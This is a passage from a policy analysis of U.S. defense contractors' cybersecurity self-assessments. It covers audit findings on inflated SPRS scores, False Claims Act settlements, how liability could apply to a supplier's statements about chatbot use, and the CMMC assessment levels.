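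The owner could arrive at a much higher score without deliberately lying. Counting the half-finished authentication and the unvalidated encryption as done gives 99. If the owner also assumes that the outside IT provider scans the server and reads the logs, the score rises to 109.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *NIST Requirement Notice* includes the Pentagon's assessment method, which gives very little credit for unfinished work. If a company has rolled out multifactor authentication to 75 percent of its users and has a plan for the rest, the requirement still counts as not implemented. The method is more lenient about unusual equipment. A shop loses no points for a milling machine whose old software cannot support multifactor authentication, provided its security plan describes the exception and any steps the shop takes to reduce the risk.

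The method assigns "Low" confidence to any score that a company gives itself. For a "Medium" assessment, Pentagon staff read the company's security plan and look for descriptions that do not properly address a requirement. For a "High" assessment, they also examine evidence and watch the controls work, preferably on site.

### The inspector general's audits

The Pentagon's inspector general was checking contractors before SPRS scores existed, when a company promised to implement NIST SP 800-171 simply by bidding. *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had Pentagon contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors dropped 17, mostly because the contract had expired or the company kept no CUI on its own systems. They assessed the other nine and one more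 company from an earlier audit.

Seven of the ten allowed weak passwords, and six had not fixed known vulnerabilities promptly. The report's summary lists seven contractors without full multifactor authentication, but its detailed account lists nine. The sample was not statistical, so these rates do not generalize to the other 12,000 companies.

A system administrator at one company told the auditors that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses and not standard for them. An official at another company considered it unnecessary because the building had strong physical security. Both companies had the 7012 clause in their contracts. The contracting offices had no process for checking compliance and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. According to GAO, the Pentagon created the CMMC program in response to this audit.

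The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered ten research contractors. The audit's project manager described them in Federal News Network's *University researchers don't do a good job of protecting military information* as a mix of universities, nonprofit institutes and companies. The auditors found weaknesses at all ten, but no single weakness at more than five. Five had not protected CUI on removable media such as flash drives, four had not enforced multifactor authentication or strong passwords, and two had not encrypted their workstations.

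A failure rate of ten out of ten sounds worse than it is. A company with an independent 99 percent chance of meeting each requirement would have only a one-in-three chance of meeting all 110. A contractor whose only fault was leaving old user accounts open would lose a single point. The contracts in this audit predated the scoring rule, and the auditors did not compare their findings with any score. The audit shows that contractors commonly broke the rules, which a DoD Office of Inspector General special report later confirmed across five audits from 2018 to 2023, but it does not measure how much companies exaggerated their scores.

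### DIBCAC's comparison

The best measurement comes from the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), the Pentagon's team of contractor assessors. DIBCAC's Nick DelRosso presented the results in September 2022 at an online meeting of The Cyber AB, the body that accredits private CMMC assessors. According to Etactics' *Cyber AB September Town Hall* (2022), a company blog's account of the meeting, DIBCAC compared 16 self-scores with the results of its own Medium assessments. The self-scores averaged 56.125 and DIBCAC's averaged -57.75, a gap of nearly 114 points.

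Sixteen is a small sample, and the assessors read security plans instead of testing computers. A plan that only restates a requirement fails this review even if the company does what it should. Peerless, a compliance vendor, estimates that at least 60 requirements, worth 164 points, call for a policy document. On that estimate, a company with flawless technology and no usable documents could score as low as -54, close to the average DIBCAC found. Some of the 114 points may therefore reflect poor paperwork rather than unprotected drawings. The self-scores were still wrong, because the scoring method counts paperwork.

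DIBCAC announced in March 2022 that it would begin these reviews. Over the next four months, DelRosso said, 156 contractors cut their own scores by more than 100 points, according to *CMMC Update* in a newsletter for contractors (Snodgrass, 2022). No requirement is worth more than five points, so each of these companies must have changed its answer on at least 21 requirements, which a few close calls about wording are unlikely to explain.

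One company went from 110 to -203. A true score of -203 would mean the company did not even limit who could log in, so it probably had not worked through the list for at least one of the two filings. Some companies raised their scores over the same period, though DelRosso did not say how many. The 156 cannot be converted to a rate without knowing how many companies had scores on file.

*Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) ‐ Assessments*, by DIBCAC officials Henderson and Spence (2022), lists the ten requirements that companies failed most often. Validated encryption came first and multifactor authentication second, and all five of the machine shop's gaps are on the list. But the ten made up only 29 percent of the failures in DelRosso's figures, so fixing those ten would leave most of the failures in place.

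Two contractors that settled False Claims Act cases had reported high security scores. MORSECORP reported 104 before an outside assessment put its score at -142, according to *What your SPRS score actually means in 2026* (Singh, 2026). LOGZONE claimed a perfect 110, according to Kiteworks.

### What contractors told survey firms in 2026

Two surveys came out in August 2026, a month after the Pentagon suspended the move to outside audits. The companies that commissioned them, CyberSheath and Kiteworks, sell compliance products and gain if contractors feel unprepared.

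Merrill Research surveyed 302 US contractors for CyberSheath's *2026 State of The Defense Industrial Base* (2026). The average SPRS score was 51, up from 33 in 2025, and it had been negative in each of the three years before that, according to MeriTalk. Only 67 percent of respondents had submitted a score. The share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94 percent in 2024 to 89 percent in 2025 and 65 percent in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*. Only 1 percent felt fully ready for a CMMC assessment, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

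The falling confidence may be a good sign. In 2024 the average score was -12, and a company can be quite sure that a bad score is accurate. By 2026 companies were reporting much higher scores but were less sure of them. They may have improved their security and also learned how strict an assessor would be, or they may have raised their scores faster than their security. It is unclear which from the survey, because nobody checked the answers.

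In Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, 96 percent of respondents were confident that their score would hold up under scrutiny, a much higher figure than CyberSheath's, although the two surveys asked different questions. Only 60 percent reported having a current score on file, according to MeriTalk, so at least 36 percent were confident in a score without having a current one on file. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* reports that 80 percent of the companies with the weakest scores were still confident, and that 48 percent of all respondents did not know that their self-assessment duties continued during the suspension.

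Kiteworks' headline finding is weaker. The company, which sells a platform for exchanging sensitive data, counted only 29 percent of contractors as having both a current score and a platform with FedRAMP authorization. The FedRAMP rule applies only to outside cloud services, so the 29 percent leaves out some companies that may be fully compliant on their own servers.

### Why the scores ran high

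DelRosso's team suspected that many companies did not understand the requirements. He said a common misconception was that multifactor authentication applies only to connections with outside systems, when DIBCAC expects it for any connection beyond the user's own machine. Companies can also misunderstand the encryption requirement, which covers more than using an approved algorithm. The software that runs the algorithm must have passed separate government tests.

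The 110 requirements also break down into 320 smaller objectives, and a company that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. An owner who scores the company on the 110 requirements alone will usually give it a higher score than an assessor who checks all 320 objectives.

Even Pentagon officials can disagree about whether a contractor has met a security requirement. In the 2022 audit, the acting head of a research office insisted that one contractor had met the requirement to encrypt CUI on its workstations. The auditors replied that the contractor was relying on physical security, which would not do enough to stop an insider. A small contractor with no IT staff is unlikely to judge such questions correctly on its own.

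Companies can also leave out systems that should count. A machine shop might score its server carefully but forget the flash drive that a machinist uses to carry drawings to the milling machine. A company loses five points for failing to control removable media. Outside providers cause more trouble, because a company must decide whether its IT provider is a cloud service before it knows whether the FedRAMP rule applies. The Cyber AB complained about the lack of guidance on this in an August 2026 letter to the Pentagon, posted with its *Press Releases* (2026).

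In the same letter, the Cyber AB, which has to meet the 110 requirements itself, wrote that its self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that a practice assessment and DIBCAC's assessment later provided. It blamed a conflict of interest, since IT staff who report problems to their bosses may appear to be confessing to poor work. The Cyber AB has a stake in this argument because its business depends on outside audits. But if the organization that accredits the assessors could not assess itself rigorously, a 40-person shop probably cannot either. The shop would have to ask its IT provider for most of the answers, and the provider would be grading its own service.

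Aerospace Corporation's *Supplier Performance Risk System* (2021) explains that under the 2020 rule, contracting officers had to verify that a bidder had a score on record. A company could lose the contract if it had no score, but a careless score usually had no consequences because few companies could expect a visit to check it.

The Pentagon set no passing score, according to PubKGroup's *Parsing the Meaning of Performance Risk Scores*, so a company could have honestly reported a score of -50 and still bid. This suggests that exaggeration was not always a calculated way to win work. Some owners may have feared that a buyer would hold a low score against them, and others may have entered 110 because the form asked for a number. The incentive to exaggerate has since grown, because the CMMC rules that took effect in November 2025 set a minimum score, which Singh puts at 88 for even conditional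 Level 2 status.

### Were the audited companies worse than the rest?

Contractors can fairly object that assessors did not visit typical companies. The Department of Defense says it may order a Medium or High assessment because a program is critical, or because a program office thinks the risk justifies more than a self-score. False Claims Act cases start with someone's suspicion. If officials choose companies where they expect problems, the gaps they find will be larger than average.

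But the selection could also work the other way. A critical program may well attract a contractor with a large security staff. The inspector general's 2019 sample left out companies with contracts worth less than $1 million, which probably excluded many of the smallest. DIBCAC began its 2022 reviews partly to learn more about small companies. The 156 contractors that sharply lowered their scores did so at the prospect of a review, before an assessor had told them the scores were wrong.

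Nobody appears to have assessed a random sample of contractors, so the average exaggeration is unknown. Even an exaggeration of 38 points, a third of DIBCAC's 114, would mean that a company reporting a perfect 110 really scored 72, well short of the 88 it now needs for conditional status.

### Saying "we do not use DeepSeek"

Suppose the drone's prime contractor asks the machine shop to state that it does not use DeepSeek on the project. The shop's owner is much less likely to misunderstand this statement than the 110 requirements, because it has no scoring weights or plans of action and does not depend on whether an encryption module has passed a federal test. AI models inside other companies' software still leave some room for confusion.

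A rule against using chatbots is harder to check than a security setting. Contractors in both of the inspector general's audits proved that they had fixed a problem by sending the auditors a screenshot of a setting, but a screenshot can't prove that none of a company's 40 employees opened a chatbot last month. The owner may also check only the office computers and forget about phones. Asking the staff would help only if they answered truthfully, and an employee who had broken the rule would have a reason not to.

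A yes-or-no statement also doesn't allow a partly good answer. The machine shop could file a score of 93, admit its gaps and still bid for work. But if it admits that one employee used DeepSeek once, it may lose the order, so it is more tempted to answer "no" without checking than to report a 93 as 110.

The prime could not rely on the shop's security score instead. The two requirements closest to the chatbot problem, controlling where CUI flows and limiting the use of outside systems, are worth one point each. A shop that failed only these two could truthfully file a score of 108 out of 110, even if its machinists could paste drawing notes into any website.

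The events of 2022 suggest that companies correct their claims when they expect someone to check them. DIBCAC could easily make that threat because every contractor was supposed to have a security plan that an assessor could read remotely. To make the same threat about AI use, the prime would need a record of which AI tools the shop's staff had used, and neither section 1532 nor the 7012 clause requires the shop to keep one.

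## Do False Claims Act cases deter false statements?

The contractors that lowered their own scores in 2022 expected government assessors to visit. A contractor that leaves an inflated score on file also risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act. Congress passed the Act in 1863 to punish suppliers who cheated the Union Army, and in 2021 the Justice Department began a campaign to use it against contractors that break cybersecurity rules. The Act can apply to a supplier at any tier, even one without a Pentagon contract. But the department has announced only about five settlements a year with defense companies, which is probably too few to deter a small supplier that weighs the odds.

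### What the government must prove

A company is liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for government money, causes someone else to submit one, or makes a false statement that is material to one. Cybersecurity cases mostly depend on falsity, materiality and knowledge.

The false claim is usually an invoice, and every figure in it may be correct. If a company delivers 500 housings and bills for 500, the government has to find the falsehood elsewhere. It may be in a separate statement, such as an inflated security score that helped the company win the contract, or in an omission. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an invoice can be false if it describes what the company supplied but misleads by leaving out a breach of an important requirement.

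A falsehood is material if it could naturally influence the government's decision to pay. In *Escobar*, the Court called this a demanding standard. A contract term that makes a rule a condition of payment helps the government's case but doesn't prove materiality by itself. If officials knew about a breach and paid in full anyway, that is strong evidence that the rule was not material. This gives contractors a decent argument, because the Pentagon set no passing score for years and rarely checked the scores it received. Aerojet Rocketdyne, a rocket-engine maker, made a similar argument, saying it had told the government it did not fully comply. In 2019 a federal judge in California let the case continue because the company had allegedly not revealed how far short it fell. Aerojet settled during the trial in 2022, before a jury could decide the point.

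Under the Act, knowledge means actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud, but an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness is not enough. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that knowledge depends on what the company actually believed when it submitted the claim. An owner who misread the multifactor authentication rule may therefore be liable if they suspected the reading was wrong and filed the score anyway, but is not liable if the misreading was sincere.

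MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, shows how an honest error can become a knowing one. According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, it filed a score of 104 in January 2021, and a consultant told it in July 2022 that the true score was -142. Until then, it could have argued that it had misunderstood the rules. It did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. Aerojet's well-publicized $9 million settlement, also in July 2022, did not prompt MORSECORP to fix its score.

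### Triple damages and the whistleblower's share

A company that loses in court pays three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of about $14,300 to $28,600 for each false claim at 2025 rates. If the company reports the violation within 30 days and cooperates, the court may reduce the damages to double the government's loss. Companies that settle also tend to pay about double. For example, half of the $8.4 million Raytheon and Nightwing paid was restitution, according to the Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *Price of Fraud*.

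The government's loss is hard to measure in these cases because it usually received working parts or the services it ordered. It also paid for information protection, which has no market price. The two full settlement agreements discussed below each include a restitution figure but no explanation of how the parties arrived at it.

A private person can sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files the suit under seal, so the company doesn't learn of it while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take over. If the department takes over, the whistleblower receives 15 to 25 percent of any recovery. Otherwise, the share is 25 to 30 percent. The company must also pay a successful whistleblower's legal fees, and the Act forbids it to retaliate.

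### Liability without an invoice

The machine shop in the drone example bills the actuator maker, which bills the prime, which bills the Pentagon. If the shop leaves the drawing on an unprotected server, the prime may submit a false invoice without knowing it. The prime is not liable without that knowledge, but the shop can be liable for *causing* the false claim.

The Supreme Court applied this rule to a subcontractor in *United States v. Bornstein* (1976). The company had sold falsely marked electron tubes to a manufacturer of Army radio kits, which sent the government 35 invoices. The Court based the number of penalties on the subcontractor's own acts and counted three, one for each shipment it had sent. A supplier may therefore face far fewer penalties than there are invoices further up the chain.

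Damages can still be large. The Justice Department obtained a $34.6 million civil settlement from SPI, an aluminum supplier, for causing a contractor to bill NASA and the Missile Defense Agency for parts that did not meet specifications. But a supplier can have a better defense for failing to protect a drawing than for delivering a faulty part. A manufacturer knows it must not falsify test results, whatever its purchase order says, but a machine shop may learn of the 110 security requirements only from a clause in its order. If the buyer forgot to include the 7012 clause, the shop has a good argument that it did not know its conduct would make anyone's invoice false.

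### The settlements

The table lists the Aerojet case and nine later settlements involving Pentagon contracts. It may leave out some cases. Most of the companies admitted no liability, so the last column gives allegations unless otherwise noted.

| Company and date | Payment | Tier | Who exposed it | What the company claimed and what the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne, July 2022 | $9 million | Prime | Former employee, who received $2.6 million | Misrepresented its compliance; no scores published |
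| MORSECORP, March 2025 | $4.6 million | Prime | Whistleblower, $851,000 | Claimed 104; a consultant found -142 (admitted) |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | $8.4 million | Prime and subcontractor | Former engineering director, $1,512,000 | No security plan for a system used on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital, July 2025 | $1.75 million | Prime | The company itself | Gave a foreign third party access to sensitive defense information |
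| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, September 2025 | $875,000 | Prime | Two former cybersecurity staff, $201,250 | Claimed 98, for a computer system that did not exist |
| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | $421,234 | Supplier | Former quality-control manager, $65,291 | Inadequate protection of drawings; no scores published |
| LOGZONE, June 2026 | $507,144 | Prime | Pentagon assessors | Claimed 110; assessed at -170 |
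| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | $2,042,518 | Prime | Former employee, $375,823 | Did not meet NIST SP 800-171; no scores published |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | $13 million | Prime | Former cybersecurity director, $2.35 million | Unprotected cloud storage and missing security plans |
| Johnson Controls, November 2026 | $5 million | Prime and subcontractor | Former employee, $850,000 | Poor control of access to protected information |

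Whistleblowers exposed eight of the ten cases, and several had jobs with a direct view of the problem. Raytheon's whistleblower was a former director of engineering, according to the Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*. ILC's whistleblower had run its cybersecurity. Aerojet's whistleblower, Brian Markus, received 29 percent of that settlement, based on figures in Defense Daily's *Aerojet Rocketdyne To Pay $9 Million To Resolve Cybersecurity Violations In Contracts*. His share was high because the department declined to take over the case.

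According to the Justice Department's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000*, Georgia Tech reported one cybersecurity score for its whole campus, even though it had no campus-wide IT system. The government alleged that the score described a "fictitious" environment and that the lab doing the defense research ran no antivirus software until December 2021.

Aero Turbine reported itself, according to *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* (Subject to Inquiry, 2025). ILC's parent company, Ingersoll Rand, told CyberScoop that it learned of the problem after buying ILC in June 2024 and had fixed it by October (Starks, 2026, *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*). The alleged violations dated back to 2018, and the previous owner had apparently not fixed them in the six years before the sale.

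The public record does not show which Honeywell contract was involved. The Justice Department's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M* (2026) mentions a single Pentagon contract, with false claims from April 2020 through December 2023. The department's *Honeywell Settlement Agreement* (2026) identifies that contract only by reference to a letter it sent Honeywell's lawyers on August 18, 2026. The documents also differ on the scope of the problem, since the release refers to one of Honeywell's networks and the agreement names two, Grey and Gold.

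### LOGZONE

In March 2021 the Navy hired LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, to help manage property for the Naval Oceanographic Command at Stennis Space Center in Mississippi. In November 2022 the Navy awarded the company a second contract for support services there. According to the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with LOGZONE, both contracts included the 7012 clause and the clauses on security scores.

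LOGZONE filed a perfect score of 110 on October 13, 2021. DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment team, completed a Medium assessment on February 2, 2024, and scored the company at -170, which is 280 points lower. Poor paperwork could explain some of the gap, since this was only a Medium assessment. Neglect during the 28 months between the scores could also have contributed, but few companies could have lost 280 points that way in that time.

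DIBCAC's findings led to the case, according to the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144*. No whistleblower was involved. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), a law-firm post, says the government's theory had two parts, the false score and the invoices. The settlement agreement defines the misconduct more narrowly, covering only invoices that LOGZONE submitted from May 2021 to March 2025 while knowing that it had not met the security requirements. The perfect score appears in the background section, where it helps explain why the government suspected something worse than an oversight.

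LOGZONE filed its score of 110 more than six months after the first contract was awarded, so the score could not have helped it win that contract. The score was on file when the Navy awarded the second.

LOGZONE could have raised a serious materiality defense. The Pentagon's assessors, DIBCAC, knew about the -170 score in February 2024, yet the Navy paid invoices for another 13 months. Under *Escobar*, payment with knowledge of a breach is evidence that the breach was not material. The government could have replied that DIBCAC's knowledge was not the Navy contracting officer's knowledge. LOGZONE agreed to pay, so neither side had to make these arguments.

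The Navy had paid LOGZONE $682,193 under the two contracts. The settlement was $507,144, or 74 percent of that revenue, and half of it was restitution. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) concludes that the company therefore paid double damages, where a court could have awarded triple. Triple damages on the same restitution would have been about $761,000. If LOGZONE sent one invoice a month, penalties on 47 invoices would have added $670,000 to $1.35 million. A loss at trial could have cost the company two to three times what the Navy had paid it, before its own legal fees, which helps explain why companies settle.

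Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) points out that LOGZONE did not sell cybersecurity services. The company manages property for an oceanographic office, and it lost most of its contract revenue because of the state of its own computers.

### Swiss Automation

Swiss Automation, an Illinois company that machines metal parts, is the closest real counterpart to the machine shop in the drone example. It supplied parts to Pentagon contractors and received technical drawings to make them. Its quality-control manager, Jaime Gomez, sued in August 2022, and the company settled in December 2025.

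The government's case covered purchase orders from Swiss Automation's customers. The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* with the company lists nine, dated March 2022 to October 2023, although two entries have the same number and date. One order is dated 14 months after Gomez sued. According to the agreement, the company knowingly failed to provide the security that the 7012 clause required for the drawings and so "caused the submission" of false claims.

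The government alleged that Swiss Automation knew the security rules applied to suppliers as well as prime contractors, according to the Justice Department's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234*. The public documents do not show how it knew. Gomez's original complaint did not mention the 7012 clause, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, so government investigators appear to have reframed the case. Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025) notes that the agreement does not name any missing security controls, so other machine shops cannot tell from it which failures will lead to a lawsuit.

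Swiss Automation paid 2.9 times the restitution amount of $146,231, a much higher multiple than LOGZONE's. Gomez received $65,291, more than three years after filing. The agreement left open his claims for legal fees and alleged retaliation. Swiss Automation did not admit liability, and no court ruled on whether it had broken the law.

The case shows that the Act can reach a parts supplier through its customers' invoices. Crowell & Moring's *An ITAR-ly Critical Reminder of Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) calls the settlement a sign that enforcement extends beyond prime contractors to smaller suppliers. The department's legal theory does cover smaller suppliers, but Swiss Automation is the only company in the table that the government pursued solely as a supplier.

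### A rough estimate of the threat

The expected cost of a violation is the chance of a case multiplied by the amount paid. The nine settlements since the start of 2025 average about five a year. The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 rule creating the CMMC program that roughly 80,000 companies would need Level 2 or higher, the levels for firms that hold CUI. The median settlement was Honeywell's $2.04 million.

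| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Settlements per year | 5 |
| Companies that hold CUI | 80,000 |
| Chance of a settlement in a given year | 1 in 16,000 |
| Median payment | $2.04 million |
| Expected cost per company per year | About $130 |

The mean payment of about $4.1 million gives an expected cost of about $250. The smallest payments in the table, by Swiss Automation and LOGZONE, give about $30.

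Compliance costs far more than a company can expect to pay in settlements. The Pentagon estimated that a small company would spend about $105,000 every three years, or $35,000 a year, on an outside Level 2 assessment and the related paperwork. That estimate excludes the security work itself, which the 7012 clause already required. At the median payment, the Justice Department would need about 1,400 settlements a year to raise the expected cost to $35,000.

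This calculation spreads the risk over all companies, including those that follow the rules. If only one company in ten were breaking them, the expected cost for each violator would rise to about $1,300, which would not change the conclusion.

### What the estimate leaves out

A case can harm a company beyond the payment. Both full agreements bar the company from charging the government for its own investigation, legal defense and corrective work, which it might otherwise have recovered through contract prices. They also leave the government free to suspend or debar the company, prosecute it or pursue individual employees. A prime may drop a supplier during a long investigation, before anyone has proved anything. Debarment could close a shop that earns most of its income from defense work.

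These costs alone do not make compliance worth the money. Even if a case would destroy a company worth $10 million, a 1-in-16,000 annual chance of a case would add only about $625 a year to its expected costs. That chance would have to rise to about 1 in 290 for the company to save money by spending $35,000 on compliance.

The odds that a false statement will lead to a case are probably rising. The settlements announced in 2025 came from suits filed as early as 2021, so the current number reflects past whistleblowing, and some newer cases must still be under seal. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm and Government Contractors* counted six cybersecurity settlements by the Justice Department's Fraud Section by the end of July 2025, including some that did not involve defense contracts. Lawyers told Starks that a forthcoming overhaul of federal rules could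 expose more companies.

The odds also vary by company. A large contractor employs security managers who can recognize a false score, have seen the evidence against it and may know a lawyer. A 40-person shop that pays an outside provider for IT may have nobody in that position. The Swiss Automation case came from a quality manager, so small suppliers can face such cases, but one supplier in two years suggests an expected cost of only a few dollars a year for a lower-tier supplier.

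Companies may also act more from fear than from calculation. A security director who reads that ILC's former director received $2.35 million has more reason to speak up, which gives the employer more reason to take the director's concerns seriously. Nobody appears to have measured whether scores became more accurate after a settlement. The 2022 corrections came when contractors faced the prospect of an assessment, which they could expect even if no employee complained.

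### The challenge to whistleblower suits

The whistleblower provisions face a constitutional challenge. In September 2024, Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*, a Medicare fraud case in Florida. She held that a whistleblower who sues for the government exercises executive power, and that under the Constitution only a properly appointed officer may do so. Justice Clarence Thomas had raised the same doubt in a 2023 dissent.

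Supporters of the provisions reply that the first Congresses passed laws allowing private informers to sue, and that the Justice Department keeps control because it can take over, settle or dismiss a case. Four federal appeals courts had upheld the provisions before Mizelle ruled. The department defended the provisions on appeal, and the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, heard argument in December 2025. Whistleblowers were still collecting payments in November 2026, including Kelly Vance, the former Johnson Controls employee whose case AiSeek's *Johnson Controls agrees to pay $5 million to resolve federal cybersecurity allegations* (2026) describes. The US attorney in Atlanta helped announce that settlement.

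If the courts struck down the whistleblower provisions, the government could still sue on its own, as it did with LOGZONE, and employees could still send it tips, though they would have much less reason to. Whistleblowers started seven of the nine recent cases. Without them, there would be about one case a year, unless the Pentagon assessed many more companies.

### Applying the Act to AI use

None of the settlements in the table involves an AI tool, though a suit could be under seal. The best-known cases about false AI claims involve companies that overstated their use of AI rather than concealing it. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

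Suppose the drone's prime contractor requires every supplier to sign a statement that its staff use neither DeepSeek nor a public chatbot on the project. The machine shop's owner signs after a machinist has pasted a coating note from the controlled drawing into a free chatbot.

The statement is false, and the shop can be liable if the statement leads the prime to submit a false invoice. The shop could face a claim even if it had signed nothing, because sending the note to an unapproved service violates the 7012 clause. MORSECORP and ILC are the closest precedents. MORSECORP admitted that from 2018 to 2022 it used an outside email host that did not meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent. The government alleged that ILC stored sensitive data in a third party's cloud without proper safeguards. Both practices lasted for years, though, whereas the machinist sent one note.

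A case based only on DeepSeek use would be weaker. Section 1532, which bans DeepSeek, probably does not bind the shop and requires no certificate. If the machinist used DeepSeek only for public information, the shop would have broken no government rule, and its only falsehood would be its statement to the prime. The government would then need evidence that it cares enough about such use to withhold payment. The statute helps because it shows that Congress thought the risk serious enough to ban the product. But the Pentagon has issued no contract clause for the ban, and a defendant would argue from this that officials did not treat it as a condition of payment. The government could more easily show that it would withhold payment over the use of Claude, at least on work that section 4713 covers, because the Secretary formally excluded Claude.

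The small sums involved would discourage a lawsuit over one incident. If the shop's order was worth $30,000 and a court counted the whole price as damages, tripling it and adding one maximum penalty would give about $119,000. A colleague who saw the machinist's phone would be risking their job for a whistleblower's share of 15 to 25 percent, or $18,000 to $30,000, possibly after years of waiting.

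### When not looking counts as knowing

The shop's owner did not know about the machinist's question. Whether the law treats the owner as knowing depends on what the owner suspected when signing.

| Before signing "no", the owner | Likely result |
|---|---|
| had seen staff use a chatbot for the drone work | Actual knowledge |
| had heard that staff did so and told the foreman not to ask about it | Deliberate ignorance |
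| had dealt with one such incident, changed nothing and asked nobody | Reckless disregard |
| had received no warning and asked nobody | Uncertain |
| had asked every employee and checked the office computers, but the machinist lied | No knowledge |

The fourth row probably describes most small suppliers. In *SuperValu*, the Supreme Court described a reckless company as one that is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk that its claims are false and submits them anyway. An owner who never thought about chatbots would be careless but not aware of that risk, and the Act does not punish carelessness.

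The government has two replies. First, when Congress broadened the knowledge standard in 1986, a Senate report explained that the aim was to reach people who fail to make simple inquiries that would alert them to false claims, and an owner can ask 40 employees about AI use in one email. Second, the Court in *SuperValu* left open whether a risk can be so obvious that a company counts as reckless even without noticing it. As more people learn that employees use AI without permission, it will become harder to believe an owner who claims never to have considered the possibility. A jury could also infer awareness from the form itself, because a question about chatbots shows that the buyer sees a risk.

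The prime can strengthen the case against a careless owner by warning suppliers on the form that employees often use AI tools without telling anyone, and by asking the owner to describe the checks made before signing. An owner who then makes no checks has consciously ignored a stated risk, and one who invents them has told a second lie, which is easier to prove. A form that asks only for a statement "to the best of our knowledge" weakens the case, because an owner who knows nothing can sign it truthfully.

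The machinist knew about the chatbot, and a company usually answers for what its employees do at work. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), however, the D.C. Circuit held that the government cannot prove knowledge by combining facts that different employees held innocently. The machinist had never heard of the statement, and the owner who signed it had never heard of the chatbot. Under that ruling, the company did not knowingly make a false claim unless at least one person knew enough to recognize that the statement was false.

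The ruling gives companies an awkward incentive not to monitor staff, because an owner who does may discover facts that make the next statement knowingly false. An owner who never looks is safer on the knowledge element, provided no warning has arrived. But the 7012 clause requires a company that holds CUI to control where it goes and review its system logs. In the Johnson Controls case, the government alleged that the company failed to control access to protected information because it did not know enough about its own systems. That allegation concerned security and did not establish that ignorance amounts to knowledge, but it does show that an owner can break the security rules by not looking. An owner who knows that the shop has skipped the required checks may also be unable to bill for the work honestly, regardless of what the machinist did.

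## What did outside audits find, and why were they suspended?

Under the False Claims Act, a company owner who never checks compliance can face less legal risk than one who does. An outside audit removes that choice because someone else checks. The Pentagon built the CMMC program around such audits, and private assessors certified about 2,000 contractors between early 2025 and August 2026. But in July 2026, four months before outside audits were due to become a common condition of contracts, the Pentagon suspended the requirement.

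### The three levels

The level a contract requires depends on the information the company will handle. GAO describes the levels in its March 2026 report on the program.

| Level | Information | Requirements | Who assesses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year | In force |
| 2 (Self) | CUI that is not defense-related | 110 | The company, every three years | In force, now for defense CUI too |
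| 2 (C3PAO) | Defense-related CUI | 110 | A private assessment firm, every three years | Suspended |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | DIBCAC, the Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | Suspended |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still complies. The program office chooses the level, the contracting officer puts it in the solicitation, and a bidder must reach it by the time the Pentagon awards the contract.

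The Pentagon planned to introduce the program in four phases. The first began on November 10, 2025, and relied on self-assessments. The second would have made outside assessments common from November 10, 2026. The third would have added Level 3, and the fourth would have extended the program to all covered contracts by late 2028.

Few of the officials who had to apply these rules had completed training on them. The program's managers wanted about 113,000 Pentagon acquisition staff to take an introductory online course in the first year, but GAO found that 267 had finished it by September 2025.

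### What an assessor examines

A C3PAO (CMMC third-party assessment organization) is a private firm that the Cyber AB has authorized to assess contractors. It must first pass a DIBCAC assessment against the same 110 requirements. The contractor chooses and pays its C3PAO, as a public company does its financial auditor, so a C3PAO that fails many clients could lose business. The Cyber AB enforces a code of conduct to counter the pressure to pass clients.

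The assessors read the company's policies and technical records, interview employees and test some of the security measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In the Medium assessments that DIBCAC ran in 2022, staff only read security plans. A machine shop could pass that kind of review with a well-written password policy, but a C3PAO can also ask a machinist to log in to check whether the shop follows it.

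To earn full Level 2 status, a company must meet all 110 requirements. The CMMC regulation also allows a 180-day conditional status for a company that scores at least 88 and has a plan to close its remaining gaps. With one exception for encryption, the company can postpone only requirements worth one point.

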